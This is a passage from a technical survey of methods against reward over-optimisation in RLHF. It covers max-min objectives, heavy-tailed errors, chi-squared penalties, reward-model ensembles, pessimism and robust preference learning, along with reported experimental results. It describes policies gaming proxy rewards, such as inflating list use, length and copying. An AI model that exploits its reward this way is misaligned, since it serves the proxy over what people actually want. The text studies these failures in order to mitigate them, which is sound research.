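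The two formulas agree on whether a gain is certain, since both are positive exactly when $m>\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. They differ only in how they rank policies. The max-min objective also has the same form as that of Karwowski and colleagues. Dividing it by $\rho$ gives the movement along the proxy minus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$ times the movement at right angles to it. This factor is the tangent of the angle whose cosine is $\rho$, which is 53 degrees for a correlation of 0.6. Weighting situations by the reference policy's visits lets the designer measure this angle.

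Best-of-$n$ sampling illustrates how much optimisation the guarantee allows. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.6. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-$n$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$.

| $n$ | Average proxy reward | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.26 | −0.18 |
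| 100 | 2.51 | 49.25 | −3.74 |

The guarantee is highest for three samples and negative for eight or more. If the proxy's errors were unrelated to its score, ten samples would gain $0.6\times1.54=0.92$. The difference arises because the worst-case reward rises with the proxy score and then falls, as the true reward did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. For ten samples, the worst-case reward is −0.9 at one standard deviation below the average proxy score, 0.8 at one above, and −1.2 at two above. This fall is compatible with a correlation of 0.6 across ordinary responses, because very high scores are too rare to affect the correlation much.

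### Adding what the designer knows

An opponent who can choose any reward with the required correlation with the proxy may choose an absurd one. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Linear Max-Min, for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. In traffic control, the features might be commuting time, speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. The opponent chooses non-negative weights that satisfy the same conditions on mean, variance and correlation.

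The worst weights no longer have a simple formula, but they can be found by solving a quadratic programme. To speed this up, Liu and colleagues transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal size under the reference policy, then set any negative weight to zero. This changes which weights are allowed, because a non-negative weight on a transformed feature can mean a negative weight on an original one. The method still identifies which features leave a policy most exposed, and a designer can use this to correct the proxy.

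Both methods need the ratio $w$, which Liu and colleagues estimate with another neural network, a *discriminator* trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of $w$. In each round of training, they collect new behaviour from the policy, update the discriminator, calculate the divergence and adjust the policy to raise the objective. Their bound on the discriminator's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many samples.

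### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in five environments where earlier researchers had found that policies exploit the proxy:

- In *Traffic*, the proxy rewards vehicle speed in place of short commuting times.
- In *Pandemic*, it leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In *Glucose*, it measures a patient's expected costs instead of their blood sugar.
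- In *Tomato*, it includes a bonus for standing at a sprinkler as well as a reward for watering tomatoes.
- In *RLHF*, a language model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

They also tested ORPO with a more thoroughly trained discriminator, to separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of a better estimate of $w$. Every result is an average over five training runs. The table shows gains over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of reward under that policy.

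| | True: ORPO | True: ORPO, better discriminator | True: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO, better discriminator | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 10.3 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
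| RLHF | 8.3 | – | 5.4 | −1.8 | – | −0.1 |

The max-min policy has a better worst-case score than ordinary ORPO in all five environments, although ORPO with the better discriminator beats it in Tomato. But Liu and colleagues calculate these scores on their own uncertainty set, using the correlation they chose for training. The max-min policy is optimised for this score, so a better result mainly confirms that the optimisation worked.

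Ordinary ORPO earned more true reward than max-min in Traffic, Tomato and RLHF, and less in Pandemic and Glucose. ORPO had an advantage, because its penalty strength came from a search that used the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues chose the correlation for their own method by its worst-case score. This choice mattered, because only two of the nine correlations they tried in Traffic produced policies that beat the reference policy.

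Every worst-case score in the table is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these policies beats the reference policy. All the max-min policies do beat it, by amounts that couldn't be predicted from the guarantee. The enormous negative scores come from rare situations. By the formula, ORPO's score in Pandemic implies a chi-squared divergence of about 55 trillion, which is possible only if the policy sometimes does things that the reference policy almost never does. Such a score is a useful warning of this behaviour, but a poor estimate of how much reward the policy will lose because of it.

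The linear variant produced more informative guarantees. When the opponent could use only the features in the proxy, the Linear Max-Min policy had a worst case of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, so it was guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. When the opponent could also use features that appear only in the true reward, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The policy's gain in true reward was 16.5 in Traffic, close to the best result, and 3.7 in Pandemic, well above the others. Knowing roughly what the true reward depends on helped more here than guarding against every reward with the assumed correlation to the proxy.

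The RLHF experiment used a very small proxy model, so it doesn't show how the method would work on a current language model. The differences in raw reward were also slight. The reference policy scored 15.97, a baseline that combines several reward models 16.12, max-min 16.32 and ORPO 16.51.

### Errors with heavy tails

All these penalties assume that extreme errors are rare enough under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how a KL penalty behaves when they are not. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If the error $\Delta$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ under that policy is infinite for every positive $\tau$, so the KL bound no longer limits the optimised policy's average error.

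Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, but rarely gives a response with an enormous error. Suppose that, for any $t$ above 1, an error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy. The policy can raise its average proxy reward by at least 10 by moving a probability of slightly more than $10/t$ onto responses whose error exceeds $t$.

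| Size of error $t$ | Probability moved | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same increase would take at least 50 nats. The true reward hardly changes, because the policy rarely does anything different. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the true reward in their theorem does not collapse. The proxy can rise without limit while the true reward stays close to that of the reference policy.

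Selecting responses by a threshold has a related weakness. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, the average true reward of responses above the threshold returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. A quantiliser with a very small $q$ would therefore pick responses whose high scores come almost entirely from error. The cap still limits the harm, but the gain in true reward over the reference policy disappears as $q$ shrinks.

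Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models probably violate it. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer, and optimising against it can lower the true reward even if none of its errors is extreme.

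They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 30,000 random strings and of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked mostly light-tailed, though the result for the larger model on random strings was ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found little to exploit. A policy that output the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. A reward from another source, such as trading profits, could also have much heavier tails.

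One remedy is to limit the reward to a fixed range, which rules out extreme values. This is sensible when the extremes are errors, but not when they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would ignore huge losses if its reward stopped falling beyond some point.

Another remedy is to penalise the chi-squared divergence, which in the table grows as the KL divergence shrinks. Audrey Huang and colleagues developed this idea for language models in 2024, under the name *chi-squared preference optimisation*. Their method modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The original method relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

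$$\hat r(y)=\tau\log w(y)+\text{constant}$$

so it can treat $\tau\log w$ as the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which changes the expression to $\tau\,(w+\log w)$. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

This small change has a large effect on responses that the proxy badly overrates. With $\tau=1$, suppose the proxy scores a one-in-a-million response 10 points above all the others. Under the KL penalty alone, the policy can make that response 22,000 times as likely, so that it appears about 2% of the time. With the added chi-squared term, it becomes only about nine times as likely. Huang and colleagues proved that their method can compete with any policy whose responses the comparison data cover well, even if the data do not cover every other policy. The drawback is that the same limit applies when the high score is correct,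 so an excellent but unusual response also becomes only about nine times as likely.

The chi-squared penalty bounds the average error only if the errors have a finite variance. If they exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-1.5}$, the variance is infinite, and the policy in the table can raise its proxy reward by 10 with a chi-squared divergence that also shrinks towards zero. A cap on the probability ratio still works in this case, because it requires only a finite average error. But no limit on these ratios can protect a policy from errors in the responses that the reference policy already gives often.

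## Reward models that score cautiously: ensembles and confidence bounds

A penalty on probability ratios does not depend on how many similar responses people have judged. *Pessimism* corrects this by lowering a response's score more when the reward model is less certain. An ordinary reward model outputs a single score with no estimate of its uncertainty, so the usual solution is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and estimate uncertainty from how much their scores differ.

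### Three ways to combine scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give a response: the mean $\hat\mu$, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\hat\mu-\lambda\hat\sigma^2$.

The three rules can choose three different responses. Suppose four reward models have scored responses A, B and C, and $\lambda=0.5$.

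| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 9, 9, 10 | 7 | 0 | −1.25 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.125 |

A has the highest mean score, although one reward model gives it a 0. B has the highest minimum score. C ranks first under the variance penalty; its scores differ only slightly between reward models and are higher on average than B's.

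The cautious rules work only if the reward models share a zero point, which people's comparisons don't provide. Suppose the reward model that gave A a 0 had scored every response to this prompt 10 points higher. It would fit the comparisons equally well, and the ranking by means would stay the same, but the minimum and the variance penalty would both favour A. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small penalty during reward-model training that pushes the two rewards in each compared pair to sum to zero.

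Taking the minimum for each response is also more pessimistic than maximin over the same reward models. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 0 and 8, another scores them 8 and 0, and the policy gives each response half the time. The policy averages 4 under either model, so its worst case under maximin is 4. Taking the minimum for each response gives an average of 0, because the worst-case model can differ between responses. As with a box uncertainty set in robust linear programming, mixing the responses does not raise the worst-case score.

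### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. They treat the scores as a probability distribution $P$ for the response's true reward. They then apply Hansen and Sargent's worst case to a single response, with $\theta$ again as the price of each unit of KL divergence:

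$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}=-\theta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-R_i/\theta}\Big)$$

When $\theta$ is large, we can expand the logarithm in powers of $1/\theta$:

$$\tilde r=\hat\mu-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{2\theta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\theta^2}-\cdots$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. As $\theta$ grows, everything after $\hat\mu$ disappears and the formula becomes the mean. Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\theta)$, which is exact if $P$ is a normal distribution.

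When $\theta$ is small, it helps to take the lowest score $m$ out of the sum:

$$\tilde r=m-\theta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-(R_i-m)/\theta}\Big)$$

The remaining sum lies between 1 and $k$, so $\tilde r$ is at least $m$ and exceeds it by at most $\theta\log k$. As $\theta$ goes to zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum.

In the example, lowering $\theta$ takes the exact formula through all three choices.

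| $\theta$ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.07 | 4 | 4.46 | A |
| 1 | 1.39 | 4 | 4.05 | C |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 4 | 3.35 | B |

At $\theta=1$, the variance penalty gives A a score of −1.25, although no reward model scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can have a mean that low. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the exact formula becomes very sensitive to a single low score when $\theta$ is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a few scores, with a typical error of about 71% for five reward models.

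Averaging the scores ignores their disagreement, which is reasonable if $P$ is correct, since a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean of $P$. Taking the minimum assumes that the true reward could be as low as the lowest score. Penalising variance assumes that the scores are roughly normal, which A's are not.

Hahami and colleagues also derive the same formula with the signs reversed. If we treat $e^{r/\theta}$ as the probability that a response is good and average it over the possible rewards, uncertainty *raises* the response's score, by $\sigma^2/(2\theta)$ when the reward is normally distributed. Uncertainty therefore justifies a pessimistic score only if the designer decides that overrating a response is worse than underrating it.

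They suggest setting $\theta$ equal to $\tau$, the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, so that the designer no longer has to tune $\lambda$. They acknowledge that the two parameters have different roles and needn't be equal, and their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test the suggestion. With a KL penalty of 0.01, as in some of Coste and colleagues' experiments, $\lambda$ would be 50. Coste and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 in one of their analyses, so the suggestion could make training far more cautious than anything they tested.

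### The first experiments

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward model. Each ensemble contained five proxies, trained on the same 46,000 prompts but with different random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the comparisons deliberately mislabelled.

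The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble or penalising variance prevented over-optimisation, with or without mislabelled comparisons. Taking the mean led to over-optimisation when some labels were wrong. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

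With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Under noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy that maximised the mean had evidently been moving towards responses that only some of the reward models overrated.

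Running five reward models during training takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the memory needed by using one network with three output layers, each producing its own score. This design also reduced over-optimisation in an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The experiment stopped at three output layers on the grounds that Coste and colleagues had found no benefit from larger ensembles, but they had found a noticeable improvement from three models to four and little from four to five.

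### Errors that every member shares

Reward models trained on the same data from the same starting network are likely to make the same mistakes. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error of the mean has variance

$$c+\frac{1-c}{k}$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6 times that of a single model, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5 times. Disagreement between the models reflects only the errors they don't share. If all of them overrate a response by 2 points, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score are all 2 points too high.

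Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often.

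They combined five models at a time and used a larger reward model to compare the chosen responses with those of the policy before optimisation. The table shows win rates when the 3-billion-parameter reward models chose among 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses.

| | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
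| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Separate pretraining improved the results more than caution did. The plain mean did best except on summaries scored by smaller reward models, where the cautious rules were slightly ahead. Coste and colleagues got different results, but they saw the mean fail only with mislabelled data, in an experiment that used smaller reward models. Caution seems most valuable when the individual reward models are noisy. The larger reward model probably made all the ensembles look better than they were, because it was trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking under reinforcement learning when they used a separate language model as the judge.

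They also found errors that no ensemble prevented. In dialogue, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original text. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer errors. In each case, the individual reward models led to similar behaviour, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement between them.

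Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into that region, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Pessimism based on disagreement requires the average size of the proxy's error to be bounded by a function that increases with disagreement, an assumption Singha (2026) makes explicit in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small control tasks with simulated annotators. The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments suggest that the assumption can fail for language models.

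### Measuring uncertainty with one reward model

Another approach is to measure how far a response is from the training data. A reward model typically converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers $e$, called features, and multiplies these by a list of weights $\hat\phi$ to get the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, assume that the features are adequate and only the weights are uncertain. They measure the uncertainty of a score by

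$$U=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda_0 I+\sum_i e_ie_i^\top$$

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $b$ and $\lambda_0$ are constants. Suppose there are two features and $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the data contain much more of the first feature than of the second. A response with features $(1,0)$ has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, and one with $(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of $b$. The calculation takes little time because the designer can invert $M$ before training the policy.

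Their method, called AdvPO, doesn't subtract $U$ from each response's score. It uses an ellipsoid of possible weights and finds the worst case for the policy as a whole, measured against a set of reference responses:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \phi^\top g=\hat\phi^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

Here $g$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The formula is the same as for an ellipsoidal uncertainty set in robust linear programming, and the usual KL penalty applies as well.

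This is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, ignoring the reference responses. Each response has an uncertainty of about $b$, but their average features are $(1,0)$, whose uncertainty is only $0.1b$. If the second weight is too high, the reward model overrates the first response and underrates the second by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the average. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPO outperformed ordinary training and per-response penalties on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset in human-assisted evaluations.

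Their uncertainty formula relies on a theorem about infinitely wide networks, and it may also overstate how much we can learn from comparisons. People's votes depend on the difference between two responses, but $M$ adds up the features of each response separately. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, the votes would contain no information about the value of length, but $M$ would still treat length as a feature with plenty of data.

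A distance-based method can flag responses that every member of an ensemble overrates. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information in its features that does not help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model had features far from those of the reference policy's responses. They therefore penalise this distance during training, and they prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. They also count the responses that are statistical outliers, so that a designer can stop training when the number rises. The drawback of any such method is that an unusually good response may be as far from the reference responses as an unusually bad one.

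### When pessimism helps

The theoretical case for pessimism comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, where a policy has to learn from a fixed dataset. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, studied tasks with many steps, but a single choice is enough to show the main idea. Suppose that option $a$ has true value $v(a)$ and estimate $\hat v(a)$, and that the estimate is wrong by at most $\Gamma(a)$. The decision-maker picks the option $\hat a$ with the highest value of $\hat v-\Gamma$. If $b$ is the best option, then

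$$v(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat v(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat v(b)-\Gamma(b)\ \ge\ v(b)-2\Gamma(b)$$

The outer steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step uses the rule for choosing $\hat a$. The decision-maker therefore loses at most $2\Gamma(b)$, which depends only on how well the data cover the best option, not on how well they cover the others. Someone who maximises $\hat v$ could lose as much as $\Gamma(b)+\Gamma(\hat a)$, and $\Gamma(\hat a)$ may be very large if the data hardly cover $\hat a$.

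In the earlier example of one good option and a hundred worthless ones, a decision-maker who chose the highest estimate almost never picked the good option. If the decision-maker first subtracts 3.28 standard errors from every estimate, they pick the good option 99.9% of the time.

Jin and colleagues extended this argument to tasks with many steps by applying the penalty at each step. For a class of tasks with linear structure, they proved that no method can have a much better guarantee. In 2023 Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao extended the argument to human comparisons, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used an ellipsoid of possible weights, but they built its matrix from the differences between the features of the compared responses, which avoids the problem with length. They proved that a policy that maximises the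 estimated reward can fail where the pessimistic policy does well.

These guarantees are useful only if the data cover a good policy. If a designer hopes training will produce better answers than any that people have compared, $\Gamma(b)$ is large for those answers, so the guarantee is weak.

In 2021, Chenjun Xiao and colleagues questioned whether the theory favours pessimism at all. They studied rules that score each option in a finite set by adding a multiple of its uncertainty to its estimated value. The multiple can be negative (pessimism), zero or positive (optimism). They proved that every such rule is minimax optimal, in the sense that its worst-case regret shrinks with more data about as fast as any rule's can.

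For example, suppose one option's estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and another's has a standard error of 1. The pessimistic rule subtracts one standard error from each estimate, and the optimistic rule adds one. The middle columns of the table show how often each rule picks the wrong option when the true values differ by 0.5. The last column gives the largest expected regret over all possible differences.

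| | Errors if the well-measured option is better | Errors if the poorly measured option is better | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 8% | 65% | 0.46 |
| Neutral | 31% | 31% | 0.17 |
| Optimistic | 65% | 8% | 0.46 |

Pessimism helps when the well-measured option is better and hurts by the same amount when it is not. The neutral rule is the best of the three here by minimax regret. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can be close to the best in every case. To justify pessimism, they had to introduce a criterion that gives less weight to cases where the value of the best option is hard to estimate.

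The argument for pessimism in language models therefore depends on the assumption that unfamiliar responses are usually worse than familiar ones. This is plausible when the data come from a competent policy, and more so when an optimiser has searched a huge number of unfamiliar responses for the highest score. Xiao and colleagues' result applies when the number of options stays fixed as the data grow, but a language model can give far more responses than anyone could compare.

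### An opponent who must fit the data

Ensembles and ellipsoids limit the opponent to rewards near the ones that the designer has already estimated. In 2024 Zhihan Liu and colleagues allowed the opponent to choose *any* reward function but added a charge for fitting people's comparisons badly. Write $L(r)$ for the usual loss when a reward model is trained on the comparisons, $\eta$ for its weight, and $\pi_0$ for a baseline policy, such as the one that gives the preferred responses in the data. Their objective is

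$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\eta L(r)\Big\}$$

Subtracting the baseline's reward removes the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to $r$ changes nothing.

It seems to require training a policy and an adversarial reward model together, but a substitution removes the reward model. Under their conditions, the maximum and minimum can trade places. For any fixed $r$, the best policy $\pi_r$ then satisfies $r=\tau\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\log Z$, where $Z$ depends only on the prompt. At this policy, $\mathbb E_{\pi_r}[r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\tau\log Z$. Subtracting $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r]$ cancels $\tau\log Z$, so apart from a constant the problem becomes

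$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{\eta L\big(\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)-\tau\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\log\pi]\Big\}$$

The first term is the direct preference optimisation loss, and the second is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Developers can therefore guard against this opponent by adding an imitation term to a method they already use.

The imitation term corrects a known weakness of direct preference optimisation, whose loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Training can therefore lower both probabilities as long as it lowers the rejected one more, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. With the imitation term, halving the probability of every baseline response adds $\tau\log2$ to the loss. The protection depends on the quality of the baseline responses, because an error in the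 comparisons that favours a bad response also adds that response to those the policy is trained to imitate.

### Cautious best-of-$N$

Designers can also apply pessimism after training, when they select among $N$ responses. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the proxy's average squared error on responses from the reference policy. Best-of-$N$ makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses it returns is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.1 with a hundred samples. With ten thousand it is 1, which is already the largest possible error, so the bound guarantees nothing.

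Audrey Huang and colleagues, who had developed chi-squared preference optimisation, proposed a different way of selecting responses in 2025. It approximates the policy that maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ratio of each response's new and old probabilities:

$$w(y)=\max\Big\{\frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\tau},\,0\Big\}$$

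where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio rises linearly with the score, whereas it rises exponentially under a KL penalty. To sample from this policy, the designer draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to $w$. As $N$ grows, the results approach a fixed policy, so drawing more samples does no harm.

To compare this policy with a better one, let $C$ be 1 plus the better policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. If $\tau=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the average reward of the selected responses is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt C$ below that of the better policy's responses, however many samples the designer draws beyond the number needed to approximate this policy well. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=100$, the gap is at most 0.2. But the designer needs rough values of $\varepsilon$ and $C$ to choose $\tau$.

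Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method, which Block helped develop, is too conservative. They say it penalises all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and struggles to beat best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$.

Their own method, *caution*, lowers the scores of individual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The prediction error tends to be larger for unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Earlier researchers had used the same error as a bonus to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning.

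Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per question. They trained the small network only on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), but also tested it on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows percentage accuracy at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

| | GSM8K: best | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best | MATH-500: 512 | BigBench-Hard: best | BigBench-Hard: 512 |
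|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline, and accuracy at 512 samples was 9.6 points higher than with the reward model alone. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but the larger figure compares the best accuracy with caution to the reward model's accuracy at 512 samples. They also say accuracy rises steadily with $N$, although in the table it falls slightly from its peak.

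The reward model was less useful on the two harder tests, where choosing the most familiar response without it worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's scores. When a reward model is this unreliable, lowering its scores for unfamiliar responses isn't enough, and the designer would do better not to use it.

The larger prediction networks predicted the features about twice as well as the small ones, but selecting responses with them gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network worked much worse than predicting those of the reward model. With the strongest mixture of caution and reward, accuracy at 512 samples was 74.9% with random features and 81.0% with the reward model's.

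Some of the improvement probably comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final answer in a set format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model gave one of its highest scores to a long, wrong answer that ignored the format, and the penalty for unfamiliar responses moved it close to the bottom of the ranking. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from near the bottom to the top. Typical responses from this policy followed the format and were often correct, so familiar responses tended to be better. On a task where the policy's typical answer is wrong, the same penalty would favour that answer.

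## Robust learning from preference data

Pessimistic methods lower a reward model's scores after the model is trained. A designer can also intervene earlier by placing an ambiguity set around the comparison data and training for the worst distribution in that set. Researchers have used such sets to guard against wrong labels, users and prompts unlike those in the training data, and majority preferences overriding those of minorities.

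### Training on comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model implies that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, A should beat C nine times out of ten. In the model, a single reward function produces everyone's votes. If three equal groups of people rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

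Developers fit a reward model by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself with this loss, using $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. The difference in rewards then becomes a margin $h$ that depends on the policy:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(h),\qquad h=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

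Before training, every margin is 0 and every loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. To predict that 73% of people will prefer $y^+$, the policy needs a margin of 1. With $\tau=0.1$, it must change the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Errors in the votes can therefore cause large changes in the policy.

### Wrong labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a version called Dr. DPO. It replaces the average loss with

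$$-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\ell/\beta}\big]=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}$$

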